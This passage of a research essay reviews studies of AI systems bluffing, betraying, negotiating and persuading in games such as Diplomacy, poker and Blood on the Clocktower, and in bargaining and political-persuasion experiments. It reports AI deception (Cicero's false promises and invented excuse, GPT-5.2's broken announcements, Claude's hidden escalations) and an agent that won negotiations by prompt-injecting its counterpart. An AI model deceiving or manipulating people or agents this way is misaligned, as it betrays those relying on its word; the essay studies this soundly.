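The scores have standard errors of three or four percentage points, so they don't establish that Diplodocus was better than the best humans or than BRBot. But DORA's score was clearly worse. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

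BRBot trained against opponents that didn't adapt, so its training doesn't count as competitive social training. It still did well against people. In a separate test among programs, where the statistical errors were much smaller, it scored 18%, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. Training against opponents that adapt therefore seems to have helped a good deal.

However, Diplodocus also had more realistic opponents than BRBot. Pure imitation networks make more blunders than the people they copy, and BRBot may have learned to rely on those blunders. The comparison also measures only winning, and nobody counted how often any of these programs used a false signal or betrayed an ally.

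### What Cicero was made of

Meta's Cicero, from 2022, played the full game and negotiated with people in ordinary English. Its planner, which came from the same line of research as Diplodocus, combined self-play with imitation of people to predict each player's next moves and choose Cicero's. A separate language model, trained on messages from human players on the website webDiplomacy, wrote messages to suit the planned moves. If those moves included sending a French army to Marseilles, for example, the language model wrote as a French player with that plan would.

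Meta tried to make these messages honest. It trained the language model on a "truthful" subset of the human data, and trained it to write messages that matched the moves Cicero expected to make. Filters then discarded messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or seemed likely to damage Cicero's position.

In 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) point out in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* that this result alone can't show whether Cicero won through its conversation or its moves.

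### Whether Cicero deceived people

Meta's researchers described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful", and one of them wrote that it would "never intentionally backstab" an ally. Park and colleagues disputed both claims in *AI Deception*, released in 2023 and published in a journal in 2024. They read transcripts of Cicero's games and concluded that it was "an expert liar".

Their best example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia after agreeing not to. When the Russian player asked why, it answered that it had expected Russia to attack first. After a ten-minute technical failure, Cicero told another player that it had been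 on the phone with its girlfriend.

Meta's honesty training offers a partial defence. It linked each message to the plan at the time of writing, but the planner could choose different moves later. A player who sincerely promises peace, then attacks after finding a better move, has broken a promise without lying. This could explain the attack on Russia. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game* describes programs that avoid this problem by negotiating joint plans as binding contracts, but Cicero's agreements were not binding.

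A change of plan doesn't easily explain the North Sea case because, as Park and colleagues point out, Cicero had already discussed the attack with Germany before it reassured England. One possible explanation is that the reassurance was conditional. A promise to help if somebody invades doesn't correspond to any particular order for the coming turn, so a check that compares messages with planned orders could easily miss it. The filters may also have contributed. A warning to England about the attack would damage Cicero's position, so a filter that removes damaging messages would tend to block it and let a friendlier message through.

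Cicero probably made its claim about a girlfriend because human players make excuses like this, and its language model had learned to write what human players write. The claim was false and may have helped Cicero pass as a person, but it had nothing to do with the planned moves.

Meta's claim that Cicero would never intentionally betray an ally was therefore too strong, unless "intentionally" excludes moves that the planner chose because they would help Cicero win. But Park and colleagues selected individual examples and did not measure how often Cicero misled people, which matters because their definition of deception requires a regular pattern.

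### Tactics or talk

Wongkamjan and colleagues measured how often Cicero and human players broke commitments in 24 games, each with two to four people playing against copies of Cicero. They asked the people to record their planned moves before each round of negotiation, and a program then compared players' messages with their actions. Cicero broke commitments in 0.76% of its messages to humans, while humans did so in 1.5% of their messages to one another and 1.2% of their messages to Cicero.

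These rates are rough because only about half of the broken commitments that the detector flagged were real, and it missed nearly a third of the real ones. It also covered only promises about specific moves, so it could miss a false offer of alliance or a conditional promise like the one to England. Still, there is no sign that Cicero broke commitments more often than people did.

The human players nevertheless marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans. They were very poor at spotting lies, though, and correctly identified only five in 2,276 messages between humans. They also admitted to lying in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of those to other people, perhaps because they thought a program wouldn't hold a grudge.

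Cicero was less persuasive than human players. Both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted an attempt as successful when a player adopted a suggested move that had not been in their original plan. Humans persuaded other humans in 21.1% of attempts, while Cicero persuaded humans in 10.9%. Some of this gap may come from distrust, since the players knew that programs were taking part and became good at spotting them.

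Even so, a copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats, so its copies would have won about 14 games if every player had been equally good. Copies of Cicero also ended with more supply centres on average than humans who played the same countries. The gap was largest for Austria, where Cicero averaged 7.9 centres and humans averaged 1.0.

To find out how much the conversation contributed, the researchers ran another 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three sent normal messages, messages only about moves, or random messages from old human games. Copies that sent messages only about moves did best, but they gained only 0.2 more supply centres than copies that sent random messages, which could easily be chance, while copies playing France gained 2.8 more than copies playing Russia.

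This is good evidence that Cicero won mainly through tactics, but it comes from games without human players. Copies of Cicero rarely changed their plans in response to one another's suggestions, so messages had little chance to help. Nobody tested Cicero without messages against humans, who might turn against a silent player.

Negotiation seems to matter among human players. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, studied human games from webDiplomacy and found that players who built rapport, explained their reasoning or discussed moves tended to gain more supply centres. The correlations were modest, between 0.13 and 0.24, and may arise because players who are already doing well have more allies to talk to. If negotiation helps people win, Cicero did well without much of this skill because its moves were so good.

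### Where each skill came from

Libratus and Pluribus learned to bluff through self-play and refined their bluffing with calculation during play. Self-play also gave DORA enough tactical skill to beat top players in two-player Diplomacy. The ability to work with human allies came from human data. DORA and Diplodocus both trained against copies of themselves that adapted, and the most important difference between them was that Diplodocus also had a model of human play, which kept it close to human conventions.

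Cicero's conversation, including its excuses, also came from human data, but its betrayals came mostly from planning. The planner looked for moves that would help Cicero win, which often meant attacking an ally, while the language model kept writing in the friendly style it had learned from people. The combination could mislead someone without either part specialising in deception. Soares predicted this in his story about the AI and the laboratory, although Cicero's parts had more exposure to betrayal than the ones in his story, because Cicero had learned from a game full of it.

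Meta trained Cicero to be honest, so its low rate of broken promises reflects its disposition at least as much as its capability, and does not establish that it was unable to deceive. Nobody published a version without the honesty training for comparison, or used elicitation to find out how well Cicero could lie.

Cicero's weakness at persuasion is also poor evidence about the effects of competitive training. Self-play trained its planner, but its language model learned by predicting human messages, without any reward for changing another player's mind. Training the language model through self-play too would require starting with one that had already learned English from people, because, as Bakhtin and colleagues note, programs that developed a language among themselves would almost certainly not arrive at English.

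## General-purpose language models in games of bluff and alliance

Libratus could play only poker, and Cicero only Diplomacy. A general-purpose language model such as GPT-5.5 can attempt both once it has the rules and the state of the game. Most such tests are zero-shot, meaning that the model gets no examples of the task and no further training for it. If a model bluffs or betrays well under these conditions, it didn't need the long practice at a single game that Libratus had. It may still have read about the game or practised something similar during its earlier training.

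### Poker without practice

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models at two-player no-limit hold'em, the game Libratus played. Their opponent was GTO Wizard AI, which learned through self-play over hundreds of millions of hands and plays close to an equilibrium strategy. Each model played 5,000 hands from a text description of the cards and bets, without a calculator or other tools.

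Poker players measure results in big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind was 100 chips here, so losing one big blind per 100 hands means losing an average of one chip per hand. Strong professionals win about five big blinds per 100 hands. The researchers corrected the results for luck, which made each hand about ten times as informative.

| Player | Big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | −16 |
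| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −31 |
| Grok 4 | −60 |
| A player who always folds | −65 |
| GPT-4 | −136 |
| A player who acts at random | −285 |

Every language model lost to GTO Wizard AI, and GPT-4 would have lost less by folding every hand. But the losses of OpenAI's models fell from 136 to 16 big blinds per 100 hands in less than three years. Slumbot, the program that won the last annual computer poker competition in 2018, lost 19 big blinds per 100 hands to GTO Wizard AI in a 2022 match. GPT-5.3 did about as well, although it wasn't built to play poker.

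Some of the models' mistakes had nothing to do with opponents. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by mistaking whether its two cards were the same suit. Other mistakes were strategic. The models tended to look for the best action with the hand they held, without considering what they would do with other hands they could have. When its opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent would know its hand was strong. Pluribus avoided this by planning for every possible hand before it acted.

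The scores hardly measure this weakness. If Ben kept calling half of Anna's bets whatever she did, she could stop bluffing without losing anything. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to its opponents either, so the test penalises models for moves that lose chips against a perfect player, but not for bluffing too rarely or too often. Provost and colleagues think an adaptive opponent could exploit the models heavily. GPT-5.3's loss of 16 is therefore a poor measure of how well the model bluffs, though it fairly measures its play against this program.

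### Advice from people who had practised

PokerSkill (Li et al.) argues that language models know much more about poker than they use. A model that can explain the odds of a call may still apply the wrong principle to a particular hand, or lose track of its cards. In one hand, Claude Opus 4.6 held a four with two more fours on the table, but reasoned as if it held a king and a queen and had nothing.

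PokerSkill describes the situation to the model accurately, looks up advice written for that kind of situation, and narrows the choice to reasonable actions. The advice covers about 60 betting patterns and 23 hand types. With it, GPT-5.5's loss to GTO Wizard AI fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands, Claude Opus 4.6's from 20.4 to 8.0, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 17.0 to 8.7, reductions of 49% to 61%. The figure for Opus 4.7 has a margin of error of more than six big blinds, too large to say precisely how much the advice helped it.

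These models received no extra training, and no program calculated their moves during play. But the advice came from players who had competed at high stakes and spent years studying solvers, which calculate near-equilibrium strategies. It included tables of how often to raise, call or fold each starting hand in 12 situations. The models had also learned from poker books, forum discussions and published solver results in pretraining. PokerSkill therefore shows that a model can benefit from other players' competitive experience without competing itself, as the second-hand view predicts. It doesn't show that general reasoning could replace that experience. Some of the improvement probably also came from describing the cards correctly, which would help even in a game without opponents.

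GPT-5.5's unaided loss of 13 was smaller than GPT-5.3's 16, but the difference is within the margin of error. Both sets of results predate GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI released in September 2026.

### Diplomacy with negotiation

In Diplomacy, a language model has to negotiate as well as choose moves. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets any language model play the full game without special training. It turns the board into text, lists the legal moves, and gives each model a private diary. They benchmarked 13 models, each playing France in 20 games against six copies of the small model Devstral-Small.

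Larger models generally did better. OpenAI's o3 scored 41 points on a scale that rewards survival, supply centres and early wins, while Gemma 3 12B, one of the smallest models, scored 29. The scores also correlated at 0.65 with the models' positions in Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. This fits the view that strategic skill comes with general capability, but the second-hand view predicts much the same pattern, because a larger model also retains more of what people have written about Diplomacy.

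The wording of the instructions made a large difference. Smaller models often wasted turns by ordering units to stay where they were. When Duffy and colleagues told Mistral-Small in increasingly forceful terms to attack, the share of these orders fell from 59% to 24%. Devstral-Small, playing France, won three of ten games with the original instructions and nine of ten with the most aggressive ones. It hadn't learned anything new about the game in between, so its first results underestimated what it could do. A model that plays passively in a zero-shot test may only need more forceful instructions to play better.

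### Why a broken promise may not be a lie

Duffy and colleagues also measured how often four of the models broke their promises, in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out a promise from the negotiations, and another labeled it kept or broken based on the playing model's next orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises, Kimi K2 broke 51%, and the other two models fell in between.

These figures don't measure how often the models lied. As with Cicero, the models may have broken some promises because they later changed their plans. The judge also counted failing to act as a broken promise, and in the main benchmark the game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid. A model could therefore break a promise just by writing an order incorrectly.

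The kinds of promises the models broke make this more likely. They broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's unit, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues see this as a sign of strategy, because the models kept the promises that required the least sacrifice. But the researchers found elsewhere that models without Diplomacy training rarely use support orders and often get them wrong, so the promises they broke most often were also among the hardest to carry out.

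A separate experiment tested deliberate deception. Every other player considered Turkey an enemy, and the model playing Turkey was told to win them over by one of six methods. Lying persuaded another player to soften its attitude in 11% of attempts. Lies and sincere apologies both worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command ordering the other player to obey worked in 31% of attempts. Because the model was told which method to use, these results measure capability rather than a tendency to lie. They also depend heavily on the victim. Mistral-Small played all the other countries, and a stronger model might not have obeyed the fake command.

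### When talking gets in the way

Negotiation doesn't necessarily help a strong player. Without communication, o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi K2. With negotiation, its lead shrank to 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. Other players viewed o3 favourably even when it had a large army, and Duffy and colleagues suggest it was reluctant to take territory from its friends. If so, o3 was good at forming alliances but not at deciding when to end them.

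*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on planning puzzles, board games, a cooperative card game and Diplomacy. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved 59% of the planning puzzles, compared with 13% for its smaller version, o1-mini. But the paper reports that interacting with many other players could make the reasoning of strong planners like o1 less coherent. This counts against the simplest version of the general-capability view, in which a good planner automatically plans well around other people. However, o1 is now an old model, and its successors may cope much better with long conversations.

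A model may also lose because it tends to avoid betrayal. In an article for Every about the launch of the Diplomacy software, the software's creator described o3 as scheming against other models and said Claude often chose peace over victory. Only one player can win the game, so this lowers Claude's score, but it doesn't show that Claude would be bad at betrayal. People and models also negotiate differently. Li and colleagues linked rapport to success in human games and found that further training on those games made models' tactics more like people's.

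In another game, talking appeared to make one model much more dangerous. The mathematician John Nash and three colleagues designed So Long Sucker in 1950 so that a player must eventually betray an ally to win. *Deception Scales* reports how four models did at it in 2026, in short and long versions, with and without conversation. The results for two of them were:

| Model | Short game, silent | Short game, talking | Long game, silent | Long game, talking |
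|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 35% | 70% | 90% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67% | 33% | 20% | 10% |

When players can talk, Gemini's win rate rises from 35% in the short game to 90% in the longer, more complex one. The larger rise, from 9% to 90%, compares a silent short game with a long one that allows conversation. Conversation added 26 percentage points to Gemini's win rate in the short game and 20 in the long one, so its advantage from talking didn't grow with the length of the game. Most of the increase must have come from something else, perhaps better planning, although a silent player can also betray an ally through its moves. The win rates in the long games are all multiples of ten, which suggests that few long games were played.

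### A conspiracy among copies

In Blood on the Clocktower, a party game similar to Werewolf or Mafia, lying is part of the game. Each player is on a good team or an evil team, and only the evil players know who their teammates are. The evil leader, called the Demon, secretly kills a player each night. During the day, all the players discuss what they know and vote on whom to execute. The good team wins by executing the Demon in time.

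The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, ran 386 games in which copies of one model made up the good team and copies of another made up the evil team. GPT-6 Astra did best. Its rating was about 430 points above that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released seven months earlier. Patel used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the expected win rate of the stronger player is

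1 / (1 + 10<sup>−difference/400</sup>).

A difference of 430 points gives an expected win rate of 92%.

In one game, Astra played the evil team and sacrificed one of its own players. The Demon had claimed to be the Investigator, a good character who gets information about which players might be evil. An evil teammate, whose power would keep working after death, privately suggested that the Demon accuse it. The good players executed the teammate, and one of them then used a power to confirm that it had been evil. This made the Demon look like an honest Investigator. It became the most trusted player in the game and survived until the evil team won.

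This is much closer than a poker bluff to what people usually mean by deception. The lie worked because the evil players predicted what the others would check and what they would conclude from it. The evil players also cooperated in a plan that got one of them killed in the game, though that player had no reason to defect because they shared the victory. Both conspirators were copies of the same model. Astra might be worse at conspiring with a different model, since DORA worked well with copies of itself but badly with players that followed other conventions.

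The ratings combine skill at lying with skill at catching liars. Clocktower Radio, a separate leaderboard for the same game, reports the two separately. Its two highest-rated models, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, have almost the same overall rating, but Kimi won 74% of its games as the evil team, while MiMo won 58% as evil and 88% as good. Each played only about 30 matches, so the difference may be partly luck. Even so, a high overall rating alone isn't good evidence that a model is an unusually good liar.

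Astra's lead over Opus 4.6 doesn't show what caused the improvement either, because the two models come from different companies and differ in general ability, in what they trained on, and perhaps in how willing they are to deceive.

### Bluffing with nuclear weapons

The rules of Blood on the Clocktower require one side to lie. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied a conflict in which models could either mislead each other or tell the truth. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. They chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's move, then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action.

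Claude and GPT-5.2 acted as they had signalled in 72% to 75% of turns, and Gemini did so in 50%. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but 70% of its actions at middle levels and 60% at high levels were more aggressive than it had announced. In one game, it wrote privately that its rival probably expected more restraint and that a sudden escalation would exploit this.

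Payne calls this spontaneous deception. The models did decide when to mislead, but they didn't have to think of the idea, because the form they filled in each turn had separate spaces for the signal and the action, and the two could differ. The experiment shows that models use deception when a game gives them the option, which is weaker evidence than if they had invented it. But the models chose their signal and action together, so a mismatch can't be the result of a later change of plan, which is one innocent explanation for broken promises in Diplomacy.

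Payne's most striking example is less clear. For most of one game, GPT-5.2 threatened larger escalations than it carried out. On the second-to-last turn, it signalled level 350 on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, but acted at level 80. On the last turn, it both signalled and chose level 725, a large nuclear attack, and a rule that simulates accidents raised this to 1,000. Gemini, playing the other side, had wrongly expected another bluff. Payne sees this as a model exploiting its reputation for empty threats. The earlier bluffs did make the last threat less believable, but that threat was honest, and GPT-5.2 may not have planned the sequence.

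The models were less impressive at judging when to settle. Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from minimal ones to surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. Payne's *Shall we play a game?* (2026) also reports that when one side used battlefield nuclear weapons, the other reduced its level of violence only 25% of the time. The models may be unable to identify when a concession would help, or they may overplay the role of a tough leader. It is hard to tell which from 21 games between three models.

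### Promises at the dinner table

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, studied false promises in simpler games, where they could compare what models planned, said and did. Groups of five models played the same game for ten rounds. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then made its choice after hearing the others. The researchers instructed each model to maximise its own outcome. They did not tell it to lie, but they asked separately what it would do and what it would say.

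In one of the games, the Diner's Dilemma, five people each order either a cheap or an expensive meal and split the bill equally. If everyone orders the cheap meal, each gets 3 points. If one person orders the expensive meal, they get 6.8 and the others get 1.8 each. Switching to the expensive meal gains a diner 3.8 points whatever the others do, but if all five switch, each gets only 2. A selfish diner therefore wants to order the expensive meal while persuading everyone else to order the cheap one.

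In groups of identical models, GPT-5.2 broke its announcements in this game 97% of the time, and Llama 4 Maverick did so 98% of the time. The players had usually already written in their private plans that they would do something different. The GPT-5.2 players promised to order the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one, so each ended up with 2 points. The Llama players announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one, so each ended up with 3, but it is hard to see what they gained from the false announcements. Only GPT-5.2's behaviour is a good candidate for strategic deception as usually defined. Its lies didn't fool the other copies for long, and the copies rated their trust in one another close to the lowest score on a five-point scale.

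The same lies were much more successful against a different model, Llama, so their success depended at least as much on the listener as on the liar. When one copy of Llama played with four copies of GPT-5.2, it averaged 0.82 points per round while they averaged 2.37. With four copies of Claude Opus 4.6, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. Llama tended to believe the others' announcements and order the cheap meal. It did even worse when it spoke last, after hearing every false promise.

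No model lied at a constant rate. Across the six games, GPT-5.2 broke between 15% and 97% of its announcements, and Claude broke between zero and 62%. Their behaviour also changed as they gained experience with the other players. When all five players were copies of Claude, it broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, only 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both at first promised to order the cheap meal and usually broke the promise. By the fourth round, both were announcing that they would order the expensive meal and then ordering it.

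In a different game, where at least one player has to make a sacrifice for the group, GPT-5.2 instead broke more of its announcements over time, from 10% in the first round to more than 30% by the fifth. The models were adapting to notes about earlier rounds, since their networks didn't change during these games. But the results fit the commenters' point about Ngo's argument, that rivals can teach either honesty or lying, depending on what happens to liars. Claude and GPT-5.2 also made false promises in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, before they had any experience of these particular rivals.

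Models can also make false announcements when they have little to gain from them. In the Weakest Link game, each player chooses how much effort to make, and everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. A player therefore gains nothing by tricking the others into working harder than she does. Claude did what it announced in all 1,000 decisions. GPT-5.2 broke 57% of its announcements in the first round and Llama broke 72%, though both rates fell to about 10% by the end. A cautious player might announce a high effort to encourage the others, then make a lower one in case someone else does too. The announcement would still be false, but it would be meant to protect the player rather than to exploit anyone.

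Shi and colleagues warn that the private plans are also text the model generates, and may not reflect how it reached its decision. The plans at least show that a model can write down a plan to mislead others and then follow it.

### What the models had already learned

Developers of the leading models don't publish full training histories, so outsiders can't tell how much practice these models had before the tests. A model that looks like a beginner at Diplomacy may have played thousands of similar games. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena* lists a version of Diplomacy as an environment for training runs and ranks 15 models on it. This shows that the tools to train on the game are available, though not that any particular company has done so. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes public leaderboards for Werewolf and poker, which may give developers another reason to let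 their models practise.

The same uncertainty affects the improvements over time. OpenAI could have reduced the models' losses between GPT-4 and GPT-5.3 by improving their general reasoning, giving them more text about poker, or training them on games. The size comparisons in Diplomacy are slightly less ambiguous, but the larger models there came from several companies that may have trained them differently.

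Even if we knew a model's complete training history, we couldn't rule out the influence of human text. The six games that Shi and colleagues used appeared in academic work between 1985 and 1995, and researchers have analysed them many times since. Payne based his simulation partly on the work of Cold War strategists whose books were probably in the models' training data. A model could rely less on memorised text in a newly invented game, but it could still reuse tricks from older games.

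The tests are also weak evidence of how well these models would do against people, since nearly all of the opponents were other programs. Llama 4 Maverick kept ordering the cheap meal after many rounds of broken promises, and most human diners would probably have stopped sooner.

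## Negotiation and persuasion experiments

Cicero won at Diplomacy mainly through its moves, so we can learn little from its games about how well a program can bargain. A game in which two people divide a pile of goods tests bargaining more directly, because they can get a better share only by talking.

### Pretending to want the books

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained a small program to bargain in English over a pile of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, and the whole pile is worth 10 points to each player. The players exchange messages, then each records who gets what. If their records differ, or if they give up without a deal, both score zero.

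The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a network to imitate them. It wrote fluent messages but gave in too easily, so they tried two ways of making it bargain for points. The first was reinforcement learning, in which the network practised against a copy of the imitation network, with the points it scored as the reward. The second was planning, in which the network wrote ten candidates for each message, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the candidate with the best average result.

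A program that used both methods negotiated with a person over four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat was worth 5 points to the program, and everything else was worth nothing. To the person, each hat was worth 2 points, the ball 2 and each book 1. The program first offered the person the ball in return for everything else. When the person refused, it replied that it needed the hats and the person could have the rest. The person agreed, and the program scored 10 points to the person's 6.

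The program lost no points by giving up the books, but the person couldn't know that. The second offer was worth 6 points to the person, up from 2 for the first, so it looked like a generous concession. If the program had asked only for the hats at the start, the person might have held out for one of them, leaving the program with 5 points.

Lewis and colleagues found many cases like this and concluded that their programs had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to. But a program that opens by asking for nearly everything, because its partner sometimes agrees, would produce the same conversation. The researchers did not report how often the programs did this, or test whether they stopped when their partner could see the programs' values.

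We also don't know how much of the feint came from people. The program learned all its English from human negotiations, along with the habit of trading one item for another and how to predict a partner's replies. Lewis and colleagues describe the people in their data as generally honest, so imitation alone would rarely produce a feint, and pursuing points probably made feints more common. But people who haggle often ask for more than they expect to get. Without a count of feints in the human data, we can't tell whether the program invented this one or learned it from people and used it more often.

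The paper calls the training self-play, but the practice partner never learned. When the researchers let both sides learn, their messages drifted away from English. This was therefore not competitive social training. The program got much better at beating its practice partner, but not at bargaining with people:

| Version | Average score against the imitation network | Average score against people | Negotiations with people that ended in a deal |
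|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 77% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67% |
| Planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72% |
| Both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57% |

The trained programs tended to repeat the same demand every turn. This worked against the imitation network, but people often chose to walk away with nothing rather than agree. Planning alone earned the most against people, and it required no practice, only a search using what the program had already learned from human conversations.

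### Whether toughness pays

Large language models can negotiate without training in competitive social environments, so researchers can compare strategies by changing only the instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Every agent negotiated with every other, producing about 120,000 negotiations. They bargained over the price of a chair, where one side's gain was the other's loss, and over a lease and a job offer, where both sides could gain by trading concessions on different issues.

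Another model rated each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached more deals, so they earned more points overall in the negotiations over leases and jobs. But among agents that reached a deal, warm ones got worse terms and dominant ones got better terms. For example, a warm agent that earned 50 points per deal and reached one 80% of the time would average 40 points, while a less warm agent that earned 60 points per deal but reached one only 60% of the time would average 36.

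These are correlations, and people who wrote warm instructions may have written better instructions in other ways. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) proposes setting warmth and dominance directly and varying them in small steps. It notes that experiments with human negotiators conflict. In one, a warm style led to worse results in bargaining over a fixed amount. In another, displays of positive emotion helped close deals and win concessions. Anger won concessions only from people with poor alternatives.

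The overall winner of the competition told its agent to prepare by reasoning step by step about its goals, when to walk away, and what the other side probably wanted. The agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and claimed more value than 93% of agents, and its counterparts were among the most satisfied. Its success through careful planning fits the general-capability view.

The agent that claimed the most value used a very different method, prompt injection. It hid commands in its messages that made the other agent reveal its bargaining position. This is a clear case of manipulation, because it bypassed the other agent's judgement. The attack would be useless against a person. The agent's counterparts were so dissatisfied with these negotiations that their ratings put it in the bottom 4%.

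GPT-4o-mini's weights didn't change during the competition. The participants tested their instructions, saw how their agents did in a preliminary round, and revised the instructions for the final. They therefore did the competitive learning themselves and passed what they learned to the model as written advice, much as expert players did in PokerSkill.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for the company's employees, following instructions based on interviews. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, Opus got better deals and the people on the losing side didn't notice.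 Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, differences between the employees are unlikely to explain Opus's advantage. The result favours the view that general capability improves bargaining, although Opus may also have had more practice at negotiating in training.

Capable models can still be soft negotiators. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) reviews earlier research and notes that people can exploit these models through persistence, and that the models tend to concede where a person would hold out. This could reflect disposition, since developers train them to be agreeable assistants. If so, firmer instructions might help, as they did in Diplomacy.

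### Model size against training for persuasion

A negotiator wants a better deal, while a persuader wants to change what someone believes. Unlike manipulation, honest persuasion gives people true and relevant reasons that they can judge for themselves. Most persuasion experiments measure how far an opinion moves, which doesn't distinguish honest persuasion from manipulation because an invented statistic may move someone as far as a real one.

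*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of general capability with specific training. In the study, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. In an average condition, agreement ended about nine points higher than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

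To isolate the effect of scale, the researchers gave a range of open models the same basic training in conversation. They also trained some models specifically to persuade, using two methods. The first trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. The second used 56,283 conversations to train a separate model to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. The persuader then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the separate model picked the one with the largest predicted shift.

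| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in pretraining, with the same conversational training | 1.8 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the replies, for open models | 2.3 |
| A second model picks the replies, for commercial models | 0.6 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | 0.3, which could be chance |
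| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that training after pretraining, along with instructions, will probably add more persuasive power in the near future than scale will. But this depends on the size of the increase in scale. Their smallest and largest open models differed about 5,000-fold in compute. On the trend they found, a difference that large adds nearly seven points, about three times what the second model added. General capability therefore explains much of the gap between a weak persuader and a strong one.

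Among the commercial models, by contrast, scale didn't reliably predict persuasiveness. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found differences between leading models in experiments with 19,145 people. All seven models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Nobody outside the companies can say which part of the training caused these differences, as with the game results.

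Specific training can also make up for a lack of scale. When the second model picked its replies, a small Llama model rose from about six points to about nine, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o, which had used an estimated 50 times as much computing. But the Llama model wrote all those replies itself and its network didn't change, so the method resembles eliciting an existing skill more than teaching a new one.

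This training also didn't involve rivals. The second model learned from a fixed record of how people had responded, and those people weren't trying to beat the persuader or getting better at resisting it. Each model was the only one trying to persuade its listener, whereas other researchers have trained models to win audiences from competitors.

Rewarding a model for persuasion could still make it less truthful without teaching it to deceive strategically. Persuasive models made many checkable claims, and the settings that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling a large Llama model to make facts up did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason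 people changed their minds.

### Against champions and professionals

Competitive debaters spend years learning to win arguments against rivals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared these debaters with AI models and several other groups. Participants rated a political position before and after a text chat with a persuader, without being told whether it was a person or an AI.

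| Persuader | Background | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | No selection or preparation | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 |
| The best online workers | Roughly the top 10% of 1,154 in a tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | An average of nine years in competitions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
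| AI models | Instructions to provide information | 13 to 14 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation, yet they did only about one point better than the best online workers, a difference that could be due to chance. Selecting naturally persuasive people apparently worked almost as well as years of competition. But debating may be the wrong kind of practice, because debaters usually argue against an opponent in front of judges rather than trying to change one stranger's mind.

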